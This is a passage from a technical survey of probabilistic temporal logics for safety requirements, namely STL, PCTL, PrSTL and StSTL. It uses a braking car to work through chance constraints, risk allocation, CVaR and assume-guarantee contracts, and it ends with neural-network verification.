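The separate limit on needless braking also fits in one line: G₀₋₁₀(braking → gap ≤ 30 m). The arrow means "if … then", and φ → ψ abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ. The formula allows the car to brake only when the vehicle ahead is at most 30 metres away, which is the 29-metre trigger distance plus the permitted 1-metre error.

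### Putting the probability around the whole formula

STL itself has no probabilities, since it judges one run at a time. The simplest extension leaves the formula alone and bounds the probability that a random run satisfies it. For the braking car, this gives

P(G₀₋₁₀(gap > 2 m)) ≥ 0.9999.

This matches the English requirement, in which the exposure is one approach. The formula does not include the distribution of approaches, which has to be stated alongside it. Farahani and colleagues use this form to control linear systems with random disturbances. They treat the robustness degree as a random quantity, and a run passes if its degree is positive.

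Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) also bounds the probability that a whole run has a property, but for models with a finite number of states. These are usually Markov chains, which jump from state to state with fixed probabilities, or Markov decision processes, in which a controller also chooses an action in each state. PCTL has formulas about states and formulas about runs. A run formula has the form X φ (φ holds in the next state), φ U≤k ψ (φ holds until ψ does, within k steps) or φ U ψ (the same without a step limit). The operator P≥p turns a run formula into a state formula, which is true in a state if runs that start there satisfy the run formula with probability at least p. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that must avoid failure for 10 steps with probability at least 90%.

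The correlated camera from the last section is a Markov chain with two states. A bad frame follows a bad frame with probability 0.95, and for 1 frame in 10,000 to be bad overall, a good frame must turn bad with probability 0.000005. The PCTL formula P≤0.0001(true U≤10 bad) requires that a bad frame come up within 10 frames with probability at most 1 in 10,000. To check it, a program computes the probability xₖ of reaching the bad state within k frames, starting from a good one:

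x₀ = 0 and xₖ₊₁ = 0.000005 + 0.999995 × xₖ.

After 10 frames the result is 0.00005, so the formula is true in the good state. With a limit of 40 frames, or 2 seconds, the result is 0.0002 and the formula is false. In a Markov decision process, the program also takes the worst action at each step if the goal is a guarantee for every controller, or the best action if the goal is to find a good controller.

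The calculation is exact for the model, but the model must have a finite number of states. Gap and speed vary continuously, so they have to be divided into cells. Cells of 0.25 metres and 0.25 metres per second give 400 × 80 = 32,000 states for the last 100 metres at speeds up to 20 metres per second, which a computer can easily handle. Six signals with 100 cells each would give a trillion states.

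### Putting the probability on each predicate

Sadigh and Kapoor instead change the predicates of STL. In their probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL), a predicate contains a random parameter α and holds at time t if

P(λ_α(ξ(t)) < 0) > 1 − ε,

where ξ(t) is the signal at time t, λ_α is a function that should be negative, and ε is the tolerated probability of failure. The operators ¬, ∧, ∨, G, F and U then combine these predicates. For the braking car, α could be the position of the stopped vehicle. The car knows its own position x, so its PrSTL predicate is P(2 − (α − x) < 0) > 0.9999.

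In PrSTL the probability describes what the car has learned about its surroundings, and the car's own motion is not random. A program starts from a probability distribution over α and revises it by Bayesian inference whenever a measurement arrives. The formula therefore changes during the drive, so the same position x may satisfy the predicate at one moment and fail it after the next image. If α is known exactly, PrSTL reduces to STL.

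In stochastic signal temporal logic (StSTL), signals can be random. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) uses it to write contracts between components. Its predicates are chance constraints of the form P(μ ≤ 0) ≥ p, where μ can be any function of the system's state, control inputs and random disturbances. One example is an aircraft's electrical system, where the power each load draws varies randomly. The formula G₁₋₂₀(P(charge ≥ 0.3) ≥ 0.95) requires that at each of the next 20 steps the battery be at least 30% full with probability at least 0.95. A controller designed from this and similar formulas met the bound at every time step in 500 simulated runs.

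These predicates bound the chance of failure at each moment separately, which is a weaker guarantee than the same bound over a whole run. Li and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that PCTL suits uncertainty about when events occur in a run, while many control problems concern the value of a signal at a given time. They add that chance constraints lead directly to optimisation problems that existing software can solve.

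Chance-constrained temporal logic (C2TL) also has chance constraints as predicates. According to Farahani and colleagues, it applies to deterministic systems and allows uncertainty only in the coefficients of the predicates, so it is close to PrSTL.

The name PrSTL refers to more than one logic. Yoo and Belta (2015), in *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, use it for a logic they apply to a drone that searches for hidden targets and keeps a probability distribution over where each one is. Their probability operator applies to a formula about events over time, such as "find the target within 40 minutes". Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, a tool that checks signals while a system runs, also call their language PrSTL and apply the operator to whole formulas. Their example requires that a car keep a safe distance for ten seconds with probability at least 0.99. Sadigh and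 Kapoor's grammar cannot express this requirement because it allows probabilities only on predicates. A requirement written in PrSTL therefore needs a citation to the definition it uses.

Yoo and Belta compute the probability of "globally" by multiplying the probabilities of the individual time steps, which assumes that the steps are independent. In one example, the chance of seeing the target is 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 at five successive steps, and the drone must see it at least once in steps 0 to 3 and at least once in steps 1 to 4. These events have probabilities 0.988 and 0.976, whose product is 0.964. But the two windows share three steps, so the events are dependent even if the sightings are independent, and the correct probability is 1 − 0.012 − 0.024 + 0.0048, or about 0.969. Here the product is only slightly too low, which is a safe error. The error could be much larger if one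 sighting makes the next more likely, a case that Yoo and Belta leave to future work.

| Logic | Where the probability stands | What is random | Systems it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCTL | around a property of the run | the jumps between states | finite-state models |
| PrSTL, predicate version | on each predicate | what the system has learned about its surroundings | known dynamics in uncertain surroundings |
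| StSTL | on each predicate | the signals, including disturbances and measurement noise | mainly linear systems with random terms |
| PrSTL, belief-space version | around formulas about events | the positions of hidden targets | robots that search or monitor |
| PrSTL, as in SENTIL | around any formula | the error of the sensors | signals from a running system |

### The Gaussian case

Before a computer can plan the car's braking, the requirement "with probability at least p" must be translated into a condition on the plan. This translation is exact if the uncertain quantity follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

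Let μ be the quantity that should be at most zero, with mean m and standard deviation s. Then (μ − m)/s follows the standard normal distribution, whose cumulative probability is Φ, so

P(μ ≤ 0) = Φ(−m/s).

This is at least p exactly when −m/s is at least Φ⁻¹(p), the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Rearranging gives

m + Φ⁻¹(p) × s ≤ 0,

that is, the mean plus a quantile times the standard deviation must be at most zero. Li and colleagues prove this form for linear systems whose random disturbances are normal. Sadigh and Kapoor reach the same result, although two intermediate lines of their derivation divide by the variance where they should divide by the standard deviation.

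For the braking car, μ = 2 − gap, and Φ⁻¹(0.9999) is 3.72. The constraint becomes

mean gap ≥ 2 + 3.72 × s.

If the car's distance estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the car must plan for a gap of 3.12 metres. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, it must plan for 3.86 metres. The planner solves an ordinary braking problem in which the stopped vehicle is a little closer than the best estimate.

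The standard deviation often depends on the plan as well. In PrSTL, the random coefficients α can multiply the state x, so that λ = αᵀx. If α has mean vector a and covariance matrix Σ, then λ has mean aᵀx and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx), and the constraint is

aᵀx + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) × √(xᵀΣx) < 0.

When ε is at most 0.5, the quantile is not negative and the states that satisfy the constraint form a convex set, meaning that every state on the straight line between two of them also satisfies it. With a convex cost, such as fuel or distance from the goal, a solver can then improve a plan step by step without getting stuck at one that is only locally optimal. The problem is a second-order cone program, which standard software solves quickly. When ε exceeds 0.5, the quantile is negative and, as Li and colleagues point out, the constraint is no longer convex.

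"And" and "globally" preserve this property because they only add constraints, but "or", "eventually" and "until" do not. For example, a car may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two plans hits it. The planner has to represent such choices with variables that are 0 or 1, and the time to solve these mixed-integer problems can grow exponentially with the number of choices. Sadigh and Kapoor therefore add such variables only for the parts of a formula that need them.

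Li and colleagues go further and make the constraints linear by replacing the square root of a sum of squares with the sum of the absolute values. This sum is never smaller than the root, so any plan that satisfies the linear version also satisfies the original. The linear version is more cautious, since with 100 terms the sum can be up to ten times as large as the root. In the aircraft example, the optimisation had more than 400 variables and took 0.05 seconds on average and 0.24 at worst, for a controller that makes a decision every 10 seconds.

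### Other distributions

The derivation uses the normal distribution only to find the quantile. If the distribution has another known shape, an engineer can use its quantile instead, as long as the planner can compute it for every plan under consideration. Usually the planner cannot, and researchers deal with this in different ways.

Sadigh and Kapoor suggest approximating other distributions with a normal one, but as the last section noted, a camera network's rare large errors may not fit a normal distribution. Suppose that in 999 frames out of 1,000 the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and in the remaining frame the estimate is 15 metres too long. The mean error is then 0.015 metres and the standard deviation is 0.56 metres. A normal distribution with these values gives a margin of 0.015 + 3.72 × 0.56, or about 2.1 metres, for a threshold of 0.9999. But the error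 exceeds 2.1 metres in 1 frame in 1,000, ten times the permitted rate.

Cantelli's bound holds for every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. It replaces the quantile with √(p / (1 − p)), which is about 100 for p = 0.9999. The margin for the same camera becomes 56 metres, so the car would have to stop 58 metres behind a vehicle that it nearly always locates to within a metre.

Between these extremes, Farahani and colleagues assume that each disturbance stays within a known range and that its mean lies in a known interval. They use concentration inequalities, which bound how far a sum of disturbances can stray from its mean, to obtain linear constraints that are safe but cautious. Li and colleagues treat systems that switch randomly among a few modes, such as "generator working" and "generator failed". They list every possible sequence of modes and add up the probabilities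 of those in which the inequality holds. This is exact, but two modes over 20 steps give about a million sequences.

Sampling avoids the problem if the aim is only to check a requirement. Quansah and Bonnah estimate the sensor's error distribution from pairs of true and measured values, generate many possible signals around the current reading and count how many have a positive robustness degree. Their tool accepts several kinds of distribution, including the recorded errors. But if it draws those errors one by one, it breaks up any runs of bad frames, and the last section showed how much those runs matter.

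### What "not" means

The two predicate logics, StSTL and PrSTL, define negation differently, and their papers disagree about the consequences. In StSTL, ¬ has its ordinary meaning, so the negation of "P(μ ≤ 0) ≥ p" is "P(μ ≤ 0) < p", and exactly one of the two is true. In PrSTL, negation reverses the inequality inside the probability and keeps the threshold, so the negation of "P(λ < 0) > 1 − ε" is "P(λ > 0) > 1 − ε".

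Sadigh and Kapoor correctly write in the PrSTL paper that a predicate and its negation can both be false but never both true. Li and colleagues write that both can be true. The events λ < 0 and λ > 0 cannot occur together, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. For the predicate and its negation both to be true, each probability would have to exceed 1 − ε. Then 2 × (1 − ε) would be less than 1, which requires ε greater than 0.5, but the PrSTL paper limits ε to between 0 and 0.5.

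The disagreement probably comes from an earlier version. In the 2015 preprint of *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor), ε could be anything from 0 to 1, and a remark stated that a formula and its negation could both be satisfied. For example, with ε = 0.7 and even odds, each has probability 0.5, which exceeds the threshold of 0.3. The published 2016 version changed the range and the remark. Li and colleagues cite the published version, but their description fits the preprint.

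PrSTL still does not satisfy the law of excluded middle, the rule that a statement or its negation must be true. If the car assigns probability 0.97 to the gap exceeding 2 metres, then at ε = 0.0001 neither "the gap exceeds 2 metres" nor its PrSTL negation holds.

The choice of negation matters most in "if … then" rules, because φ → ψ means ¬φ ∨ ψ. Take the rule "if the gap is below 10 metres, brake", with a required probability of 0.95, and suppose the car estimates a probability of 0.6 that the gap is below 10 metres. In PrSTL, the car may refrain from braking only if the gap is above 10 metres with probability greater than 0.95. That probability is only 0.4, so the car must brake. In StSTL, the condition "P(gap < 10 m) ≥ 0.95" is false, so the car need not brake. Copying a rule from PrSTL into StSTL unchanged can therefore make it more permissive. An engineer can keep the cautious behaviour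 in StSTL by lowering the condition's threshold to 0.05, so that the car must brake if the gap is below 10 metres with probability at least 0.05.

### The PrSTL experiments

Sadigh and Kapoor tested their method in three simulations, two with a quadrotor and one with a car. The planner used model predictive control. It computed the best control inputs for the next 20 time steps, applied the first, updated its beliefs from new sensor data and planned again.

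In the first simulation, the quadrotor had to fly to a point 1 unit away in each horizontal direction and land, under a ceiling whose position was unknown. It sensed a grid of points around its body, each labelled free or blocked, and a Bayesian classifier turned the labels into a normal distribution over the boundary of the free space. The formula required the quadrotor to be in free space with probability above 0.95 at every moment from 0.1 seconds after the start. The first plan went through the real ceiling because the first few measurements had produced a wrong estimate of the boundary. As more data arrived, the estimate improved, the plan bent downwards and the quadrotor landed safely.

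The planner enforced the formula from the beginning of this run, yet the initial plan would have ended in a collision. The 0.95, like any probability in a PrSTL formula, is a probability under the system's own belief, so a satisfied formula is only as trustworthy as the model that produced that belief.

The second simulation added uncertainty about the battery's charge. The rule was that if the quadrotor flies higher than 0.1 metres within the next 0.3 seconds, its charge must be sufficient with probability at least 0.8. The quadrotor flew high when the planner treated the charge as certain, but stayed below 0.1 metres throughout when the uncertainty was large.

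In the driving simulation, a car was to turn right at a red light while another car approached. The formula required the two cars to be at least 0.4 units apart in one of four directions at every moment, with probability at least 0.8. When the planner treated the other car's speed as exactly known, the first car turned in front of it. When the planner gave that speed a standard deviation of 0.4, the first car waited, because the uncertainty about the other car's position grows with time. By the Gaussian formula, the required distance 2 seconds ahead rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.4 × 2, or about 1.07.

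The simulations show that the planner responds to uncertainty in the expected direction. They do not test whether the constraints hold with the specified probabilities, since the paper shows only one trajectory for each setting and does not count how often the constraints held over repeated runs. The tolerances of 0.05 and 0.2 are 500 and 2,000 times the 0.0001 allowed for the braking car. Each planning step took up to 2 seconds to compute, while the quadrotor's time step was 0.03 seconds, so the paper does not show that the published program can run in real time.

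### Extensions from 2026

In PrSTL, the quality of the information does not depend on the plan, but a real robot can often improve its information, for example by moving to where its sensors work better. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) lets the planner choose its uncertainty along with its path. The predicates are Gaussian chance constraints, as before, and direct limits on the uncertainty, such as a maximum total variance for the position estimate.

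The constraint stops being convex once the variance becomes a variable. In the car's case, a standard deviation of 0.2 metres (variance 0.04) requires a mean gap of 2.74 metres, and a standard deviation of 1 metre (variance 1) requires 5.72 metres. Halfway between these two plans, the variance is 0.52 and the gap is 4.23 metres, but that variance requires 4.68 metres, so the average of two acceptable plans is unacceptable. Han and colleagues instead use the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The two plans have precisions of 25 and 1, and their average, 13, requires only 3.03 metres, so the average gap of 4.23 metres is acceptable.

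With this change, and a relaxation of the equations that describe how measurements improve the estimate, the problem becomes a mixed-integer convex program. Han and colleagues prove that solving this program gives the best possible plan whenever a plan exists. In their simulations, the robot made detours to places with good measurements without being instructed to explore. The proofs assume linear dynamics, normal distributions, a risk level below one half and future measurements that equal their predicted values. The last assumption excludes surprises, such as a camera suddenly reporting that the stopped vehicle is 5 metres closer.

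*Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) again puts one probability on the whole formula instead of a separate chance constraint on each predicate. The method first finds a tube around the planned path that contains the random deviations with probability at least 1 − δ. It then shrinks the region allowed by each predicate by the width of the tube and plans with ordinary STL. If the braking car's gap stayed within 0.8 metres of the plan throughout 9,999 approaches out of 10,000, the planner would replace gap > 2 m with gap > 2.8 m, and every run inside the tube would satisfy the original formula. The probabilistic guarantee therefore depends on the evidence for the tube's width.

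## Bounding each moment or the whole run

Suppose the car from the running example follows a lorry on a motorway, and consider 50 time steps of the drive, or 2.5 seconds. One possible requirement is that at every step, the gap exceeds 2 metres with probability at least 0.99. Another is that, with probability at least 0.99, the gap exceeds 2 metres at every step. In the notation of the last section, these are

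G₁₋₅₀(P(gap > 2 m) ≥ 0.99) and P(G₁₋₅₀(gap > 2 m)) ≥ 0.99,

where the subscripts count steps. The per-moment requirement, on the left, limits how often each step goes wrong. The whole-run requirement, on the right, limits how many drives contain any unsafe step.

Ordinary English often doesn't make clear whether a probability bound applies to each moment or to the whole run. Li and colleagues give the example of a room that must be comfortable with a confidence level above 80% "at any time during a day". If the bound applies to each moment, the room can be uncomfortable for an average of 4.8 hours a day, whereas if it applies to the whole run, the room must be comfortable all day on at least four days out of five. Their logic, StSTL, can express only the per-moment reading.

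### Fifty steps at 0.99

The per-moment requirement allows each step to be unsafe in 1 run out of 100. The probability that a whole run is safe depends on whether these are the same runs for every step, which the requirement does not specify.

| How the unsafe steps are spread over the runs | Probability that a run is safe throughout |
|---|---|
| All in the same runs, so 1 run in 100 is unsafe at all 50 steps | 0.99 |
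| Independently of each other | 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605 |
| Never two in the same run | 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.50 |

The average number of unsafe steps per run is 0.5 in all three cases. The last row is the worst possible case, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound, or Boole's inequality). To guarantee a 0.99 probability of safety for the whole run without knowing how the failures are related, an engineer can divide the permitted failure probability of 0.01 by 50 and require a 0.9998 probability of safety at each step.

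Li and colleagues' formula for the aircraft battery requires enough charge with probability 0.95 at each of 20 steps. Since 20 × 0.05 = 1, a battery could satisfy it and still run low at some step of every flight.

The two requirements sometimes coincide. When the car approaches a stationary vehicle, the gap can only shrink, so a gap that is too small at one step is too small at every later step. The probability that the whole run is safe then equals the probability that the last step is safe, so dividing the budget by 50 would be unnecessary.

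If the errors are normally distributed, the stricter threshold adds little to the required margin. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the margin is 0.70 metres for a threshold of 0.99 and 1.06 metres for 0.9998. But the camera from the last section, whose estimate is 15 metres too long in 1 frame out of 1,000, would need a margin of about 0.71 metres for 0.99 and at least 15 metres for 0.9998.

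### "Eventually" reverses the comparison

Suppose a delivery robot has to pass a checkpoint within ten time steps. It is at the checkpoint during exactly one of those steps, each equally likely. The probability that it is there is 0.1 at every step, so F₁₋₁₀(P(at checkpoint) ≥ 0.9) is false. But the robot is certain to pass the checkpoint, so P(F₁₋₁₀(at checkpoint)) is 1.

For "eventually", the whole-run probability is at least as high as the probability at the best single moment, so the per-moment requirement is stricter, whereas for "always" it is more lenient. A planner that enforces the per-moment requirement for "eventually" would try to make the robot's arrival time predictable, even if the arrival time doesn't matter. If the robot parks at the checkpoint, the difference disappears, because the probability of finding it there reaches 1 by the tenth step.

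Farahani and colleagues enforce the whole-run version by splitting "until" (and therefore "eventually") into separate events, one for each step at which the robot could first arrive. Only one of these events can happen, so their probabilities add up exactly, with no loss from the union bound. They then require each event to have an equal share of the threshold, which is 0.09 for a threshold of 0.9 and ten steps.

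The robot in the example meets this condition, since each arrival time has probability 0.1. But a robot that always arrives at step 4 fails it, because its probability of first arriving at any other step is zero. Requiring equal shares guarantees the requirement is met but rules out some of the best plans.

### Spending the budget unevenly

Equal shares can also be wasteful for "always". *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) illustrates this with a racing car that must finish as fast as possible while keeping the probability of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Driving closer to the wall saves no time on a straight but shortens the path at a corner, so the driver should take most of the permitted risk at the corner.

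They call this risk allocation. The planner chooses a separate risk δᵢ for each time step i, subject to

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N ≤ Δ,

where Δ is the permitted failure probability for the whole run. By the union bound, any such choice satisfies the whole-run requirement, so the planner can pick the one with the lowest cost.

For example, let Δ be 0.01 over 50 steps and let the car's position have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Equal shares of 0.0002 per step give a margin of 1.06 metres everywhere. Suppose the corner takes 5 steps and the planner gives each of them a risk of 0.0018, which uses 0.009 of the budget. The other 45 steps share the remaining 0.001 equally. The margin falls to 0.87 metres at the corner and rises to 1.22 metres elsewhere, and the guarantee for the whole run is still 0.99.

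Earlier planners, including one by Blackmore, used the union bound with equal shares of the permitted risk. When there are no obstacles and the schedule is fixed, optimising the shares along with the plan gives a convex problem. Obstacles and flexible schedules require a search over many such problems. Farahani and colleagues did not optimise the shares because doing so would make their linear constraints nonlinear and add variables as the formula gets longer. Planners still use the method. For example, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) replaces a joint constraint with individual ones whose risks add up to at most the permitted total.

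A plan can also have separate risk budgets for different kinds of failure. In one scenario from Ono and colleagues, a small passenger aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford by way of a scenic area. The probability of missing one of these goals must be below 1%, but the probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone may be at most 0.0001%. A single budget for the whole flight would let the planner take more risk near the storm to reach the scenic area on time.

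### Why the union bound gets worse with finer time steps

Ono and colleagues also calculate how much of the failure budget the union bound leaves unused. If no two steps can fail in the same run, the whole budget is used. With a 1% budget split evenly over 50 steps, the true failure probability is 0.995% if failures are independent. If all steps fail together, it is 0.02%, and 49/50 of the budget goes unused.

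They expect most practical problems to be close to the case with no waste, since a collision at one time step does not usually imply a collision at another. This is plausible for steps that are far apart, but not for steps that are very close together. A car that is too close to a lorry now will almost certainly still be too close a millisecond later, so failures at neighbouring steps tend to occur together.

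We can calculate the effect on the margin for the same 2.5 seconds, with a budget of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres.

| Steps per second | Steps in 2.5 seconds | Permitted risk per step | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.0002 | 1.06 m |
| 200 | 500 | 0.00002 | 1.23 m |
| 2,000 | 5,000 | 0.000002 | 1.38 m |

The margin grows without limit as the steps get shorter, even though the car and the road stay the same. If the engineer instead keeps the risk per step at 0.0002, the union bound on the failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1, which guarantees nothing.

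Longer steps don't solve the problem either, because the constraints apply only at the chosen moments. With one step per second, a car could cut in and out again between two steps, bringing the gap below 2 metres without violating any constraint.

### Handling the run as a whole

Sampling complete runs avoids the union bound, because the samples already capture the relationship between neighbouring steps. Ono and colleagues describe Blackmore's Particle Control, a planner that uses such samples in its optimisation. It takes a long time to compute and finds the exact optimum only with infinitely many samples. With finitely many, the plan may fit the sampled disturbances too closely and miss its threshold on new ones. For the braking car's threshold of 0.9999, the planner would need 10,000 sampled runs before it could allow one to fail.

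The tube method in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* works in continuous time, so it has no time steps to sum over. A feedback controller keeps the tube narrow, but every predicate, even the least important, still needs a margin for the tube's width.

A third option is to reduce each run to one number, its robustness degree. The probability that this number is positive is the whole-run probability, regardless of how the steps depend on each other. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, estimate the distribution of the robustness degree from independent runs without assuming its shape. For a model with finitely many states, they can calculate the distribution exactly by enumerating every possible signal, which is practical only for short runs with few states.

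Some measures for continuous time can be mistaken for whole-run probabilities. In *Stochastic Robustness Interval for Motion Planning with Signal Temporal Logic*, Ilyes, Ho and Lahijanian (2022) calculate a lower and an upper value between 0 and 1 for a planned path. For a predicate, both values are the probability that it holds. They take the smallest value in the window for "always" and the largest for "eventually", so finer time steps do not make the result worse. But in all three rows of their 50-step table, both values for "always" are 0.99, while the whole-run probability ranges from 0.99 down to 0.50 across the rows.

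The rule for "and" is more cautious. Two conditions with probability 0.99 each get a lower bound of 0.98, and 50 get 0.50, which is the union bound again. "Always" over 50 steps is the same as 50 conditions joined by "and", but the rule for "always" doesn't reduce the bound as the number of steps grows.

Ilyes and colleagues prove that a lower value of exactly 1 means the formula holds with probability 1. They prove no such link for values below 1. When they simulated nine plans 1,000 times each, the share of successful runs was below the lower value for six plans. For three of the six, the difference was at most 0.004, which could be chance. But one plan with a lower value of 0.568 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, and another with a lower value of 0.873 succeeded in 75.4%.

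The interval is still useful for comparing paths during planning. The planner can calculate it for an unfinished path and discard the path if no continuation could reach the required value. In one task, a robot has to reach a charger, and if it drives through a puddle it must dry off on a carpet before charging. The planner first found a route through a narrow gap beside the puddle. With more computing time, it switched to a route through the puddle and over the carpet, where the robot was less likely to hit anything. To claim a probability for the chosen path, an engineer should estimate it by simulating complete runs.

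### How bad the failure is

A whole-run threshold counts all failures equally, however severe. For example, suppose two cars both meet the requirement of 0.9999 per approach. Each stops 3 metres from the vehicle ahead in 9,999 approaches out of 10,000. In the remaining approach, car A stops 1.5 metres away and car B hits the vehicle.

Risk measures account for this difference. They start from a cost, here the robustness degree with its sign reversed, so a gap of 3 metres has a cost of −1 and a gap of 1.5 metres has a cost of 0.5. The value at risk at level β is the smallest value that a run's cost stays at or below with probability at least β. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level β is the average cost of the worst 1 − β fraction of runs.

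| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Value at risk, level 0.9999 | −1 m | −1 m |
| CVaR, level 0.9999 | 0.5 m | 2 m |

The value at risk does not distinguish the cars because it carries nearly the same information as a chance constraint. The cost is at most 0 with probability at least p exactly when the value at risk at level p is at most 0. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) notes this relationship and recommends risk measures that also reflect severity. Requiring the CVaR at level 0.9999 to be at most 0.5 metres would accept car A and reject car B. Requiring it to be at most 0 would reject both, which makes this requirement stricter than the probability threshold.

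The subscript in CVaR needs a definition because papers use opposite conventions. In the 2020 paper it is the share of bad runs, while Lindemann and colleagues use it for the share of remaining runs, so the same quantity is CVaR₀.₀₅ in the first and CVaR₀.₉₅ in the second. The 2020 paper also constrains the risk of each predicate, whereas Lindemann and colleagues measure the risk of the whole formula.

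They also use "robustness degree" for the distance between a run and the nearest failing run. This distance is zero for every failing run, so it cannot measure how severe a failure is. They call the signed value used here "robust semantics".

Even with the right measure, the signal may not capture the harm. The gap cannot fall below zero, so every collision counts as a 2-metre violation. If the car starts braking 24 metres from a stationary vehicle, it hits the vehicle at 4 metres per second (14 km/h), and if it starts at 20 metres, it hits at 8.9 metres per second (32 km/h). Lindemann and colleagues allow a cost function that gives large violations more weight, but no function of the gap can distinguish these two collisions. A requirement about severity would have to include the speed at impact.

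Lindemann and colleagues tested their method on neural networks that steer a car in the driving simulator CARLA. They ran each network 1,000 times through a double left turn at 20 km/h, with random starting positions and steering noise. One network had learned to imitate a conventional controller. Another had learned from the same controller's runs a function that marks out safe states. One requirement was that a car straying more than 1.25 metres from its path must turn back within 2 seconds and keep heading back for at least 1 second.

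Both networks met this requirement in all 1,000 runs, so they had the same failure count, but their robustness degrees differed. With 99% confidence, the degree was at least 0.58 in 85% of the imitating network's runs, against 0.47 for the other. In 95% of runs, however, it was at least 0.13 for the imitating network and 0.32 for the other. The imitating network therefore looks better if the bound must hold in 85% of runs and worse if it must hold in 95%.

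Lindemann and colleagues' 1,000 runs gave no information about the imitating network's CVaR at level 0.85. For a requirement that the car stay within 2.25 metres of its path, they limited the cost to values between −2.25 and 1.25. Their bounds on CVaR were −2.35 and 1.44, which include every possible cost. The bounds on the value at risk at the same level were only 0.09 apart. Limiting the cost also means that a car 10 metres off its path counts the same as one 3.5 metres off.

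Bounding the CVaR gets harder as the level rises, because fewer runs fall into the tail. For the braking car, the cost lies between −3 and 2 metres. By their formula, it would take about 28 million approaches to get an upper bound on the CVaR at level 0.9999 that is within half a metre of the estimate, at the same 99% confidence.

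## Choosing between a worst-case contract and a probability threshold

Collecting evidence about rare failures can take millions of approaches, as the last example showed, but a worst-case requirement needs no such evidence if engineers can prove it. They can seldom prove one for a whole car, so they work part by part and record what each proof depends on. An assume-guarantee contract is the formal version of that record.

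### What a contract consists of

A component has a set of behaviours M, which contains every combination of input and output signals that can occur in it. A contract has two sets of behaviours over the same signals, the assumption A and the guarantee G. The component satisfies the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, if every behaviour of the component that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. The contract for the braking car's controller could read as follows.

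- Assumption: the vehicle ahead is stationary, the car approaches at no more than 20 metres per second, full braking slows it by at least 8 metres per second squared, and every distance estimate is within 1 metre of the truth.
- Guarantee: the gap stays above 2 metres.

The 29-metre argument from the first section proves that the controller satisfies this contract, but the proof covers only behaviours that meet the assumption. Nuzzo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, in *A Platform-Based Design Methodology with Contracts and Related Tools*, illustrate this with an amplifier that must double any input between −1 and 1. An amplifier that doubles every number satisfies the contract, but so does one whose output is capped at 2, which gives 2 instead of 6 for an input of 3.

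The remaining definitions use the canonical form of the guarantee, in which G also includes every behaviour that violates the assumption. This does not change which components satisfy the contract.

| Term | Condition | In the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| E is a legal environment | E ⊆ A | a camera that is never more than 1 metre off, behind a stationary vehicle |
| The contract is compatible | A is not empty | some camera and road could meet the assumption |
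| The contract is consistent | G is not empty | some behaviour meets the guarantee |
| Contract C refines contract C′ | A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′ | C tolerates larger errors than C′ and keeps a larger gap |

Suppose the controller brakes at an estimated distance of T metres, and its distance estimates are off by at most e metres. The car needs 25 metres to stop and travels 1 metre between frames, so the final gap exceeds T − 26 − e metres. With T = 30, the gap stays above 2.5 metres for errors up to 1.5 metres. This contract refines the original one, so engineers can use the new controller wherever they could use the old one, though the car stops a metre farther back.

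Consistency is a weak test for a learned component because it requires only that some behaviour meets the guarantee. The contract "every estimate is within 1 metre of the truth" is consistent, since accurate behaviours exist. But no network can satisfy it, because the network has to return an estimate for every picture, and vehicles at different distances can produce the same picture.

Timing can also weaken a contract. Chen, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Network Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, write a contract as two STL formulas joined by "if … then". For the car, this gives

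G₀₋₁₀(error ≤ 1 m) → G₀₋₁₀(gap > 2 m).

If the camera makes a 3-metre error in the ninth second, after the car has stopped, the formula is true even if the gap was too small in the fifth. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Liu, Saoud and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition without this loophole. Whenever the assumption has held up to a time t, the guarantee must also have held up to t, so the error in the ninth second doesn't excuse the small gap in the fifth.

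### Proving a bound on a neural network

The controller's contract depends on the 1-metre assumption about the camera, which engineers still have to justify. Neural-network verification tools can prove bounds on a network's output by determining whether any input in a given region leads to an output outside the permitted range.

A toy network estimates distance from the brightness a of a single pixel. It has two units, max(0, a − 0.5) and max(0, 0.5 − a), and its estimate is 10 metres plus 20 times their sum. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6, each unit is between 0 and 0.1, so bounding the units separately gives an upper bound of 14 metres. The true maximum is 12 metres, because the two units are never positive at the same time. A program can find this maximum by treating brightness above and below 0.5 as separate cases. But the number of cases can double with every unit, so 30 units can produce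 a billion. Faster tools accept loose bounds like 14 metres, which tend to get looser with each layer.

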